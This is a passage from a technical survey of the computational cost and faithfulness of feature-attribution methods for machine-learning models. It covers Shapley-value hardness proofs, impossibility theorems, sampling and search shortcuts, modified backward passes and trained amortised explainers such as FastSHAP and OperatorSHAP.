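The counting argument assumes that the user can't see inside the model. Computer scientists have also studied whether an algorithm that can read every weight can be correct for every model of a certain type in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If a problem is NP-hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case of it unless P = NP, which is an open question.

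*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that exact Shapley values are hard to compute by starting from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The proof turns the conditions into a classifier made of decision trees. The classifier outputs 1 only if the assignment satisfies every condition and one extra feature is on. The input is all ones and the baseline all zeros, so every coalition of the other features corresponds to an assignment. The extra feature raises the output only when that assignment is a solution. Its Shapley value is therefore positive if a solution exists and zero otherwise, so computing it quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

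A small ReLU network can compute the same function, so the argument also applies to neural networks. Marzouk and colleagues use weighted voting in their proof for sigmoid networks. If three voters have 3, 3 and 1 votes and a motion needs 6, the third voter never changes the result and has a Shapley value of zero. Identifying such voters is hard when there are many voters and their vote counts have many digits.

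A weighted vote is a linear score with a cut-off. One gradient can provide the score's exact Shapley values, but those of the yes-or-no answer can be hard to compute. Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing exact values takes polynomial time for linear regression, single decision trees and tree ensembles that output a number, if absent features take their values from a single baseline or a finite dataset. Averaging instead over inputs consistent with the features present makes exact values NP-hard to compute, even for a decision tree on a finite dataset.

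A network can also be designed so that accurate attributions don't need many evaluations. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) describes an architecture that produces accurate Shapley values in one forward pass, but this doesn't help explain existing networks with other architectures.

Other results concern sufficient sets of features, for which changing the remaining features can never change the predicted class. According to *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), even checking whether a given set is sufficient is coNP-complete for networks with several layers, so it too has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. Finding the smallest sufficient set is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and such problems are thought to remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*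 (2025) proves the same for discrete and continuous inputs.

| Model | Exact Shapley values | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Linear score with a cut-off | Hard if the weights have many digits | Polynomial time |
| Random forest classifier | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Neural network with several layers | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The Shapley column assumes a single baseline. The decision tree and the linear score rank in opposite orders in the two columns, so a model that is easy to explain in one sense can be hard to explain in another.

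Approximation helps more with Shapley values, where sampling gives a small absolute error, than with sufficient sets. Koriche and colleagues cite a proof that, for neural networks, even finding a set within a factor of n^(1−α) of the smallest size is NP-hard for every α above zero. A fast algorithm might therefore return most of the features when a few would be enough. Greedy search avoids part of the problem by testing each set against one baseline, which takes a single model run, and by accepting a set that may not be the smallest.

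None of these results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. NP-hardness rules out only polynomial time (unless P = NP), so proving that exact explanations take exponential time would need a stronger assumption of this kind. Proofs can no longer assume the hypothesis, because OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm also counts solutions. Bounds that relied on the hypothesis may still be true, but those proofs no longer establish them.

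The refutation doesn't make explanations faster in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The refutation also doesn't affect the black-box counting argument, which concerns how much information the runs provide rather than how long the calculation takes.

### Impossibility theorems

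Some impossibility theorems concern conflicts other than the one between speed and faithfulness, though they can sound as if they rule out fast, faithful explanations. For example, Zhang and colleagues prove that an explanation can't be interpretable, consistent and "efficient" at once. In their paper, "efficient" means that the explanation reproduces the model's output on the input it explains, which is essentially completeness and is unrelated to speed.

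"Consistent" means that the same explanation applies to every input. The proof is that if a single simple function matched the model on every input, the model would itself be that function. Zhang and colleagues imagine an AI that recommends four units of insulin and gives three test results weights of 1, 1 and 2. Without the third result, the weights predict two units, but the network recommends three. More computation wouldn't help, because when the inputs interact, no set of three weights can describe the network in every situation.

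Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients, which satisfy completeness and treat features separately when the model does. They prove that, for sufficiently flexible models, such scores can be no better than guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output. Take the function 3x − x² at x = 2, with a baseline of 0. The output is 2, so completeness requires a score of +2. But the slope there is −1, so a small increase in x lowers the output. The function x also gets a score of +2 at x = 2, although its slope is +1.

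This result is nearly the opposite of a trade-off between computation and faithfulness, because exact SHAP values can fail the task however much computation they take, while the gradient succeeds for small enough changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on the changes that matter to the user. In their tests on trained networks, SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

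When features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can rely on different ones, so no full ranking of the features can be faithful to each model and also stay the same across them (*The Attribution Impossibility*, 2026). This matters to someone who retrains a model every month and expects stable explanations, but it doesn't prevent a faithful explanation of one fixed network.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that a model that performs well in a complex environment can't have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. An explanation is completely faithful in their sense if one could calculate the model's output probabilities from it to any precision. Attributions aren't meant to be that faithful, and the theorem sets no limit on partly faithful explanations. It also doesn't restrict computing time, which Suzuki and Wang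 list as future work.

### Worst cases and trained networks

Unless P = NP, the hardness results rule out a polynomial-time method that is exact for every network. But none of these theorems shows that fast, highly faithful attribution is impossible for every network. For a linear network, one gradient is enough. The networks in the proofs encode logic puzzles, and a network trained on photographs or medical records may be much easier to explain.

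*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) shows that some trained networks can be explained exactly without running every coalition individually. Its algorithm, VeriSHAP, computes upper and lower bounds on a feature's effect across a group of coalitions. If the bounds are far apart, it splits the group into coalitions with and without some other feature and computes new bounds for each part. When the bounds meet, they give the feature's exact effect for every coalition in the group.

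For x₁ in the running example, one split is enough. The effect of x₁ is 1 in every coalition without x₂ and 0 in every coalition with it. Each group has half the total weight, so its Shapley value is 0.5. For x₃, no split is necessary because its effect is always 0.2.

Boetius and colleagues applied VeriSHAP to a small convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits. They divided an image into 64 regions, which form more than 10¹⁹ coalitions. They obtained exact Shapley values in 34 seconds because the network's output stayed constant across many coalitions. Exact computation is therefore feasible for some networks beyond the usual estimated limit of about 20 features.

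Other networks were harder. On tabular data, VeriSHAP found exact values for up to 2²⁵ coalitions within its ten-minute limit. For a sonar dataset with 60 features, it bounded every value to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds but couldn't narrow the bounds to 1%. On three datasets with fewer than 60 features, it couldn't find tight bounds at all. Running time also varied with the network's activation function. For networks trained on the same mushroom data, finding exact values took 25 seconds with ReLU, 70 seconds with the smoother Swish and 670 seconds with tanh.

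A single run of an estimator took much less time than VeriSHAP, but on three of these datasets KernelSHAP ran out of GPU memory before it matched VeriSHAP's accuracy. Boetius and colleagues add that one run of an estimator doesn't show how large its error is, and that repeating KernelSHAP 100 times on the mushroom data took 346 seconds. A hundred repeats is a demanding standard, though, since five would take about 17 seconds and already give a rough idea of how much the estimates vary.

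## Getting more faithfulness from each model evaluation

Most users don't need exact attributions and would accept a good approximation that took less computation. Several methods offer one without training a second network. Some choose altered inputs more carefully or score fewer, larger features. Others change the backward pass to produce attributions that mislead less often, in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. If the target region is limited to ten forward-equivalent passes, most of these methods shift the frontier but don't reach that region.

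### Choosing coalitions

Basic KernelSHAP samples each coalition with probability proportional to its weight in the linear fit. With 100 features, about 20% of the sampled coalitions contain either 1 or 99 features, and only 8% contain between 40 and 60.

Leverage-score sampling changes these odds by drawing each coalition in proportion to its leverage, which measures how strongly its output can influence the fitted model. This leverage equals one divided by the number of coalitions of the same size, so every size from 1 to 99 is equally likely to be drawn. Draws with 1 or 99 features fall to 2% of the total, and draws with 40 to 60 rise to 21%. The fit then reweights the outputs to correct for the new odds.

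Leverage score sampling takes almost no extra computation. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* proves that, for n features, on the order of n·log n + n/ε model runs are enough for a fit whose squared error is within a factor of 1 + ε of the best linear fit's. The guarantee is less useful when features interact strongly, because even the best linear fit is then poor and the estimated scores can be further from the Shapley values.

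Running the model on each coalition and also on its complement (all the other features) removes part of this problem. In the three-feature example, x₁ alone gives 1, and x₂ and x₃ together give 1.2. The difference, −0.2, equals the Shapley value of x₁ minus those of x₂ and x₃ (0.5 − 0.5 − 0.2). The interaction between x₁ and x₂ cancels, as pairwise interactions always do in such differences, but interactions among three or more features generally don't.

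A regression-adjusted estimator handles larger interactions by fitting a more flexible model g to some of the sampled outputs. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values, so

Shapley values of f = Shapley values of g + Shapley values of (f − g)

If g is a tree model, its exact values are quick to compute, and only the remainder f − g needs sampling. Witter, Liu and Musco proposed this use of tree models in 2025.

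Suppose the fit in the three-feature example gives g = 0.9·(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂) + 0.2·x₃, which is slightly wrong. Its Shapley values are (0.45, 0.45, 0.2). In the remainder, x₁ adds 0.1 in half the orders and 0 in the rest, so its standard deviation is 0.05 instead of 0.5. Sampling then needs only a hundredth as many orders for the same precision. An additive g would not have helped, because it would change the effect of x₁ by the same amount in every order and leave the standard deviation at 0.5.

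The saving therefore depends on g capturing the interactions. The correction must use different coalitions from those used to fit g, or the estimate can be biased. Sampling Owen allows some bias instead. Fitting g also takes time, which can outweigh the saving if the original model runs very fast.

These estimators move the frontier, sometimes a long way. But they can't score 100 features with ten runs unless the model is unusually simple.

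### Pruning a greedy search

After each addition, full greedy search rescores every remaining image region, and *PhaseWin* skips most of that work. Both searches judge a set of regions S by

F(S) = f(S alone) + f(whole image) − f(everything except S)

A high value means that S is enough to produce the output and that the output is lost without S. Each candidate takes two model runs, so a full greedy search takes n(n + 1) runs, or 2,550 for 50 regions.

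PhaseWin works in rounds:

1. Score every remaining region, add the best one, and use its gain in F as a reference.
2. Shortlist the regions whose gains are above a set fraction of the reference. Discard those with almost no gain and leave the rest for the next round.
3. Put the top of the shortlist, usually 16 regions, into a window and recalculate the gains of only some of them.
4. Add a region if its new gain is still high, or occasionally postpone it. If the new gain has fallen too far below the reference, end the round and rescore everything that remains.

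In the three-feature example, the first round gives gains of 1, 1 and 0.4, which are twice the Shapley values. These gains stay the same whatever the search has already added, because F cancels interactions between pairs just as complementary coalitions do, so rescoring would not help full greedy search. In a real network, interactions among three or more features change the gains, and PhaseWin saves the most evaluations when those changes are small.

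The paper proves that the number of runs grows only in proportion to n under certain conditions. The main one is that the regions fall into a fixed number of blocks, such as the parts of an object, and that the first region from each block adds much more than the others. The table shows how much the method saved in practice:

| Task and model | Full greedy: runs, insertion area | PhaseWin: runs, insertion area |
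|---|---|---|
| Classification, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1,736, 0.824 | 872, 0.799 |
| Classification, ResNet-101 | 1,744, 0.793 | 908, 0.767 |
| Object detection, Grounding DINO, 50 regions | 2,549, 0.520 | 537, 0.479 |
| Object detection, Grounding DINO, 100 regions | 10,100, 0.546 | 2,853, 0.514 |
| Object detection, Florence-2, 50 regions | 2,548, 0.768 | 2,184, 0.762 |
| Captioning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2,932, 0.628 | 1,402, 0.616 |

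PhaseWin's saving ranges from almost 80% of the runs on Grounding DINO to 14% on Florence-2, where the gains apparently change too much for old values to predict new ones well. Running time may fall by less, because PhaseWin has to check a few regions before choosing the next ones, which limits batching.

The loss also depends on whether the classifier is right. PhaseWin kept about 95% of the full search's insertion area when the classifiers were right, but 87% when they were wrong and the researchers asked which regions supported the correct class. Someone debugging a classifier would often ask that question.

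According to the paper, most of the loss in classification comes from 13% of images, where early gains poorly predict later ones. Without these images, the gap is under 2%. But the researchers chose them because the two searches disagreed on them, so excluding them was bound to shrink the gap. A user with a new image would not know whether it was one of them.

A larger reservation, which also applies to full greedy search, is that F is high for sets that restore the output when inserted and reduce it when deleted, which is nearly what the insertion and deletion tests measure. On μ-fidelity, a form of faithfulness correlation, the plain gradient scored 0.188 on CLIP ViT-L/14, full greedy search 0.174 and PhaseWin 0.172. The gradient also takes only about three passes, so it dominates both searches on that test. Search methods are at a disadvantage when the size of the scores matters, because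 they mainly produce rankings, but their lead on insertion still doesn't carry over to every kind of faithfulness.

PhaseWin is an improvement for someone who wants a ranking that does well on removal tests and can run the model about a thousand times. It still needs far more computation than the least demanding methods.

### Searching groups before regions

A search can also save model runs by ranking large areas before looking inside them. Yang, Liu and colleagues did this for driving software that plans a path using images from six cameras (*Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, 2026). They merged neighbouring regions into groups, ran a greedy search over the groups, and then ranked the regions inside each group while keeping all the higher-ranked groups visible.

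Suppose there are 100 regions in ten groups of ten. Ranking the groups requires trying 55 candidates, and ranking the regions inside all ten groups requires another 550. Ranking all 100 regions without groups would require 5,050. The searches inside different groups can also run in parallel, since each depends only on the order of the groups.

The drawback is that a region can't leave its group. Suppose three regions in one group contribute 3 each, while another group has one region that contributes 8 and two that contribute nothing. The first group has the higher total, 9 to 8, so the most important region comes fourth. The method works best when important regions are next to each other, as they might be around a junction or the car ahead.

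The researchers compared it on 1,000 driving scenes with RISE and with EAGLE, which runs the full greedy search. Each cell gives seconds per scene, insertion area and deletion area:

| Planner | RISE | Coarse-to-fine search | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 320, 0.652, 0.424 | 268, 0.769, 0.210 | 1,289, 0.813, 0.151 |
| UniAD | 1,539, 0.735, 0.340 | 1,270, 0.776, 0.154 | 6,361, 0.876, 0.153 |
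| GenAD | 203, 0.594, 0.252 | 174, 0.778, 0.109 | 658, 0.836, 0.082 |

Coarse-to-fine search dominates RISE on all three planners. It took between a fifth and about a quarter of EAGLE's time, and on BridgeAD and GenAD it closed about three quarters of the insertion gap between RISE and EAGLE. On UniAD it closed only 29% of that gap, although its deletion area was almost identical to EAGLE's. The UniAD insertion result contradicts Yang and colleagues' description of the method's faithfulness as much closer to EAGLE's on every planner and every measure.

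The researchers also tested the heatmaps without removing anything. They summarised each heatmap by how concentrated it was, then used the summaries to predict whether the planned path would hit something. Given one scene with a collision and one without, predictions based on coarse-to-fine search ranked the pair correctly about 77% of the time on each planner, compared with 64% to 73% for RISE. This suggests that the better removal scores reflect something useful about the planner, although predicting collisions isn't the same as being faithful.

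Even so, one explanation for UniAD takes 21 minutes. That may be acceptable when investigating a crash, but it's useless in a moving car.

### Larger feature units

The PhaseWin results are a good argument for using fewer regions. On Grounding DINO, full greedy search with 50 regions took 2,549 model runs and reached an insertion area of 0.520. PhaseWin, which takes shortcuts in the search, took 2,853 runs with 100 regions and reached 0.514, with a worse deletion area too. Full search over the coarser division therefore dominated PhaseWin over the finer one.

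Larger units can even make a simple method more faithful. If we treat x₁ and x₂ in the three-feature example as one unit, leave-one-out needs three runs instead of four. It gives the pair a score of 1.0 and x₃ a score of 0.2, which are the Shapley values of the two units. Because it removes both copies together, their redundancy no longer hides their effect. The only information lost is how credit divides between x₁ and x₂.

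This depends on having the right units. If we join x₁ to x₃ instead, removing x₂ still changes nothing, so x₂ gets a score of zero.

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) builds units from the shapes in an image. It finds connected areas that are brighter or darker than a series of thresholds and fills any holes in them. It discards a shape if it overlaps too much with those already chosen. KernelSHAP then scores the shapes, replacing absent ones with grey.

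On ImageNet, averaged over three classifiers, MorphoSHAP took 0.13 seconds per image and reached an insertion area of 0.876. KernelSHAP on ordinary regions of neighbouring pixels took 0.82 seconds and reached 0.736, while Grad-CAM took 0.02 seconds and reached 0.685. MorphoSHAP is also a version of KernelSHAP, and both were limited to 1,024 coalitions. It was probably faster than the ordinary version because many images yield few shapes, and eight shapes, for example, form only 256 coalitions.

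Most of that budget was unnecessary. In a separate test on 200 images, 32 coalitions gave an insertion area of 0.871 and a deletion area of 0.264, compared with 0.875 and 0.244 for 1,024 coalitions. Beyond 256 coalitions, both scores stayed the same to three decimal places. Adding shapes through a finer set of size thresholds helped more than adding coalitions, improving the areas to 0.898 and 0.194, but the test took two and a half times as long.

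These scores would put MorphoSHAP close to the target region, but the comparison is seriously flawed because Prabhakaran and colleagues scored each method in its own units. A single step could restore a large shape for MorphoSHAP but only a small region for another method. In the three-feature example, joining x₁ and x₂ lowers the deletion area from 0.667 to 0.4, even though the order of removal is the same and the explanation is less detailed. A fair test would convert every explanation to the same regions, as the PhaseWin study did. Prabhakaran and colleagues also expect MorphoSHAP to work less well when a classifier relies on texture, such as fur, instead of distinct shapes.

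*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes MExGen, which divides a document into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. It scores the large units, then splits only the most important ones.

For a 1,000-word article with 50 sentences of 20 words each, leave-one-out on every word takes 1,001 runs. Scoring the sentences first, and then only the words in the top three, takes 51 + 60 = 111 runs. This reduction depends on the evidence being in a few sentences. If two sentences state the same fact, leave-one-out may give both a low score, and MExGen would then never score the words in either of them.

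MExGen can also use C-LIME, a version of LIME that runs the model five or ten times per unit instead of thousands of times in total. C-LIME removes only a few units at a time, which keeps the altered text close to the original. But if it removes at most three sentences at a time and the same fact appears in four, it never tests what happens when the fact is gone.

These methods need a numerical score, but a language model's answer is text. If the model reports probabilities, MExGen uses the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens. Otherwise, it scores how similar the new answer is to the original. In one example, the original answer is that Beyoncé was born and raised in Houston. With one altered passage, the model answers only that she was born there, which scores 0.4. With another, it answers that the information isn't in the text, which scores 0.01. Comparing answers allows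 MExGen to work through an API that returns only text, but the explanation then depends partly on the similarity measure.

In the researchers' tests, MExGen was more faithful than the alternatives, including asking the language model to explain itself. It makes explaining long documents practical, but it usually needs far more than ten model runs. Leave-one-out on a short text with nine or fewer units would fit within ten runs, and it could be highly faithful if no two units repeat the same evidence.

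### Changing the backward pass

All these methods still run the model many times. A modified backward pass takes about as little compute as a gradient, but it changes how credit propagates through certain operations.

Gradient times input is especially misleading for two operations in transformers. The first is multiplication, which attention uses to combine its weights with the information from each token. For the product a·b, gradient times input gives a·b to each factor, so the scores add up to twice the output. The second is normalisation, which divides a list of numbers by its overall size. For example, dividing (3, 4) by its Euclidean length, 5, turns the first entry into 0.6. For that output, gradient times input gives the 3 a score of 0.384 and the 4 a score of −0.384. The scores sum to zero because doubling the whole list wouldn't change the result.

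AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) extends relevance propagation to these operations. It gives each factor in a product half the credit, which matches the Shapley values for a zero baseline. At a normalisation step, it treats the divisor as a constant, so the entries in the example get 0.6 and 0. For the softmax that produces attention weights, it uses the ordinary derivatives and assigns the remainder to a constant term. In linear layers, it divides credit in proportion to each input's contribution.

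AttnLRP's rules cover the standard parts of transformers, for both text and images, and applying them takes about as long as an ordinary backward pass. An architecture with other operations needs new rules. Achtibat and colleagues found AttnLRP more faithful than the other methods they tested on several language models and a vision transformer.

AttnLRP is therefore the strongest candidate here for the target region, but it doesn't solve saturation. If we write the three-feature example with a ReLU, the ReLU outputs zero at the input, so no credit passes through it and the scores are still (0, 0, 0.2). A softmax that puts nearly all its weight on one token causes the same problem, because its derivatives are close to zero.

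Grad-ELLM combines gradients with attention in a different way. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* introduces it for decoder-only language models, which generate text one token at a time. In each layer it uses, the score of token i is

score = max(0, Σ w_c · λᵢ · vᵢ_c), summed over channels c

Here vᵢ is the information that attention can take from token i, and w is the gradient of the next token's raw score with respect to the attention output. The factor λᵢ measures how well token i matches the current position's query, rescaled from 0 to 1. It replaces the softmax weight, which is often nearly zero for all but a few tokens. The method then adds the scores across layers. Like any gradient method, it needs access to the model's internal values.

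On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, Grad-ELLM took 0.32 seconds per explanation. The gradient took 0.63 seconds, integrated gradients with 16 steps took 6.45, and Value Zeroing, which blanks out tokens one by one, took 45.2. Grad-ELLM may be faster than the gradient because it can stop the backward pass at the earliest layer it uses.

The study's main test blanks out words at random, giving higher odds to words with higher scores. It adjusts the odds so that every method removes the same number of words on average, then measures how much the model's predictions change. Grad-ELLM had the best average on Llama (0.919), compared with 0.887 for DeepLIFT and 0.864 for integrated gradients.

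Grad-ELLM's lead comes from one of the five datasets, BoolQ, where it scores 2.398. On the other four, it averages 0.550, slightly below DeepLIFT at 0.552, raw attention at 0.567 and Value Zeroing at 0.568. When the test keeps the high-scoring words instead, Grad-ELLM scores 0.487, below DeepLIFT and attention. The researchers also chose the number of layers that scored best for each dataset and model.

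Grad-ELLM clearly meets the computation limit, and its scores are close to those of methods that take 20 to 140 times as long. But the slower methods are a weak standard for comparison. A random baseline averaged 0.779 on the main test, higher than Value Zeroing or raw attention. The study therefore shows that extra computation improved scores little on these tests, but it doesn't show that any of the methods is highly faithful.

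### Answers with many tokens

A backward pass computes the gradient of a single number, while a language model's answer may contain hundreds of tokens. With ordinary gradients, one backward pass can still explain the whole answer, because the answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. This shortcut isn't exact for methods such as Grad-ELLM that discard negative scores, because an input token may have a positive score for one part of the answer and a negative score for another.

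Reasoning models add another problem because they write intermediate steps before answering. For example, a prompt might give three prices, and the model might write down the subtotal of the first two before adding the third. An attribution of the answer might give 0.6 to the subtotal and 0.4 to the third price. If we look only at the scores for the prompt, the first two prices seem irrelevant.

Multi-token attribution can trace the credit back another step. If the subtotal's own attribution is divided equally between the first two prices, the scores for the prompt become (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Treating the reasoning as a few blocks requires only one backward pass per block, instead of one per token.

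This works with any decoder-only model that gives access to gradients, but it depends on each step being roughly linear. An error in one step carries over to every earlier one. With a few blocks, the method can stay near the limit of ten passes. A long chain of reasoning would exceed that limit, and its scores would probably be the least reliable.

### Estimating the effect of internal activations

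Researchers can use the same shortcut to explain a network's components instead of its inputs. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two similar prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. They then repeat the first run, replacing one internal activation with its value from the second, and measure how the output changes. Testing 10,000 components this way takes about 10,000 runs.

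Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once:

estimated effect = (activation on second prompt − activation on first prompt) · gradient on first prompt

Attribution patching applies gradient times input inside the network, using activations from a second prompt as the baseline. It needs one gradient and one extra forward pass, which together take about as much compute as four forward passes. It works on any architecture where we can read activations and compute gradients, but it has the gradient's weaknesses.

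Saturated attention is a known cause of failure in gradient-based estimates. Suppose attention chooses between two tokens, and the first token's score is 10 higher, so it gets 99.995% of the weight. If replacing an activation lowers that score by 12, the weight falls to 12%, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.05 percentage points. In 2024, Kramár and colleagues proposed recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

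Gradient estimates can also fail through cancellation. Suppose the gradient predicts that a component raises the output by 5 directly and lowers it by 5 through a later layer, for an estimated effect of zero. If the later layer levels off and lowers the output by only 3, the true effect is 2. Kramár and colleagues look for such cases by running roughly one extra backward pass per layer, each blocking the gradient through a different layer.

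Because of these failures, researchers usually use the estimates to choose a shortlist, then patch those components directly. Checking 100 of the 10,000 components would bring the total to about 104 passes. This catches components whose estimates were too high, but not important ones whose estimates were too low to make the shortlist. Missing important components is a real risk, because gradients ranked transformer components poorly on the sorting task described earlier.

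Researchers can estimate how large the problem is by patching a random sample of the rejected components. If they patch 300 and find no large effects, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rejected components have one. But almost 100 of the 9,900 rejected components could still be important. The total is now about 400 passes, which is 1/25 of the number needed to test every component but still well outside the low-compute region.

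## Training an explainer in advance

The methods in the previous section compute each explanation from scratch. An amortised explainer does most of its computation during training, so each new explanation can take as little compute as a gradient. That is well within a limit of ten forward-equivalent passes if training is not counted. How faithful the scores are depends heavily on what the explainer learned from.

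### How FastSHAP learns Shapley values

FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues published in 2022, trains a network to output Shapley values without ever showing it any. Each training step takes an input and a random coalition S, and runs the model with only the features in S present. It then compares the change in output with the total score that the network gives those features:

loss = average of (v(S) − v(none) − sum of φᵢ over i in S)²

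Here v(S) is the model's output for the coalition and v(none) is its output on the baseline. A coalition size s is sampled with probability proportional to 1/(s(n − s)), so most sampled coalitions contain very few or very many features. KernelSHAP uses the same weights but solves a separate regression for every input. FastSHAP fits one network to all the inputs, so what it learns from one photograph of a dog can help it explain another.

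The scores also have to satisfy completeness. Before computing the loss, FastSHAP measures how far the scores are from the right total and divides the difference equally among the features:

φᵢ ← φᵢ + (1/n) · (v(all) − v(none) − sum of all the scores)

In the three-feature example, all six coalitions of one or two features are equally likely. Without the completeness step, the scores with the lowest loss are (0.7, 0.7, 0.4), which sum to 1.8 instead of 1.2. Subtracting 0.2 from each gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), the exact Shapley values. The same correction works for any model because the weighting is symmetric across features.

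Even the exact Shapley values leave an average squared error of 1/6 in this example. When only x₁ is present, the output is 1, but the score of x₁ predicts 0.5. Training on a single coalition can therefore move the explainer's scores away from the Shapley values, and it takes many coalitions to find the scores with the lowest average error.

The completeness step requires the model's output on both the input and the baseline, so each explanation takes one pass through the explainer and two through the model.

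### Copying an explainer or optimising a score

Another approach is to run a slow explainer on a set of inputs and train the network to copy its scores. Copying can average out random errors, but it keeps systematic ones. Suppose the slow explainer estimates Shapley values from a single random order of the features. On many inputs like the one in the example, it gives x₁ a score of 1 half the time and 0 the other half. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to output 0.5, which is correct. If the slow explainer uses leave-one-out instead, it gives x₁ a score of 0 every time, and the network learns to output 0 however many examples it is trained on.

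Researchers can also optimise a faithfulness score directly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* does this with Ra-NEM, which attaches a small network that reads an image classifier's internal activations. In each training step, the network ranks an image's pixels. The method keeps the top k pixels, with k chosen at random, and replaces the rest with zeros, a blurred copy of the image or noise. Training rewards the network when the classifier's output for the original class stays high. Each step samples one point on the insertion curve, so averaging over many values of k approximates the area under the curve.

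A pixel is either in the top k or not, so a tiny change in its score usually has no effect and gives no gradient. Ra-NEM adds random noise to the scores before ranking them and uses a smooth version of the cut-off in the backward pass.

*DeepFaith* combines copying with direct optimisation. For photographs, it starts with the scores of 14 existing explainers. For each image, it removes near-duplicate explanations, then drops any that fall in roughly the lowest 13% on any of ten faithfulness tests. The explainer network first learns to copy the remaining explanations, then gradually switches to maximising the faithfulness correlation of its own explanations.

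Both stages helped. On retinal scans, the faithfulness correlation was 0.217 with both stages, 0.101 with direct optimisation alone and 0.032 with copying alone. Deletion area, where lower is better, was 0.356 with both stages, 0.463 with copying alone and 0.830 with direct optimisation alone. The paper reports that training by direct optimisation alone went poorly from the start and failed to converge, so copying seems to provide a necessary starting point.

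### Results on physical simulations

*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) adapts FastSHAP to networks that simulate physical systems, such as spreading heat or flowing water. These networks accept data on grids of different sizes, so the explainer must too. It outputs a map of importance over space, then adds up the importance within each grid cell to get that cell's score.

They measured faithfulness with R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the scores predict across 10,000 random coalitions. A perfect explanation has an R² of 1, and a negative R² means the explanation predicts worse than always guessing the average. They also measured the scores' correlation with reference Shapley values, which they estimated from 300,000 model runs (50,000 for the wing). KernelSHAP had 1,024 runs per explanation. The wing has 64 regions and the other simulations have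 256.

| Simulation | R², KernelSHAP | R², OperatorSHAP | Correlation, KernelSHAP | Correlation, OperatorSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat on a flat surface | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Burgers' equation, a simple fluid model | 0.971 | 0.966 | 0.946 | 0.985 |
| Diffusion with sorption | 0.998 | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.913 |
| Shallow water | 0.864 | 0.881 | 0.927 | 0.964 |
| Reaction and diffusion | −0.083 | 0.292 | 0.663 | 0.932 |
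| Air around a wing | 0.822 | 0.751 | 0.977 | 0.737 |

OperatorSHAP was clearly better on reaction-diffusion, where 1,024 runs were too few for KernelSHAP, and clearly worse on the wing. Amortised Shapley values can also be accurate and still describe a model poorly. On reaction-diffusion, OperatorSHAP's scores were close to the reference values but predicted only 29% of the variation in the output, because no list of separate scores describes a model with strong interactions well.

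KernelSHAP matched OperatorSHAP's R² on the two problems where it had trailed most, but it needed 8,192 runs on reaction and diffusion, which took about 3,600 times as long as OperatorSHAP, and 2,048 on shallow water, which took about 950 times as long. By either ratio, one OperatorSHAP explanation takes about as long as 2.2 KernelSHAP runs, roughly the time expected for one explainer pass and two model runs. These ratios are not typical of the study, since KernelSHAP matched or beat OperatorSHAP's R² on the other four problems in the table with 1,024 runs.

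Integrated gradients was a stronger competitor. On the Burgers' and heat equations, it matched OperatorSHAP's R² with one or two steps, in less than twice the time and with no training. The outputs in these two simulations are close to sums of separate contributions, so a gradient describes them well. On the shallow water and reaction-diffusion simulations, integrated gradients did not match OperatorSHAP's R² with any number of steps.

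The case for training an explainer is stronger when the output is a yes-or-no decision. Stiller and colleagues also tested explanations of a yes-or-no output, namely whether the model's output was closer to its value on the full input than to its value on the baseline. This answer jumps between two values, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and integrated gradients scored every region zero. On Burgers' equation, an OperatorSHAP network trained for this question reached an R² of 0.832, compared with 0.702 for KernelSHAP with 1,024 runs.

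One of their checks gave an ambiguous result. When a flow carries a substance along at constant speed, the amount at any place depends only on the amount at one point upstream. OperatorSHAP highlighted that point, but gave its highest score to the place whose output it was explaining. Stiller and colleagues attribute this to the simulator, which has connections that pass each input value straight to the output at the same place. But the explainer has the same architecture, so the error could come from the explainer instead. Running KernelSHAP on the same input with many model evaluations would help settle this.

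### Results on heartbeats

*GRAIL* explains heartbeat classifiers using the parts of the signal that cardiologists recognise, such as the sharp spike of the QRS complex. Its slow version replaces absent parts with realistic generated ones and estimates a two-level form of Shapley values. This takes a median of 12.5 seconds per heartbeat. *GRAIL* also trains two fast explainers, both called GRAIL-fast. One copies the slow version's scores, and the other uses FastSHAP's loss.

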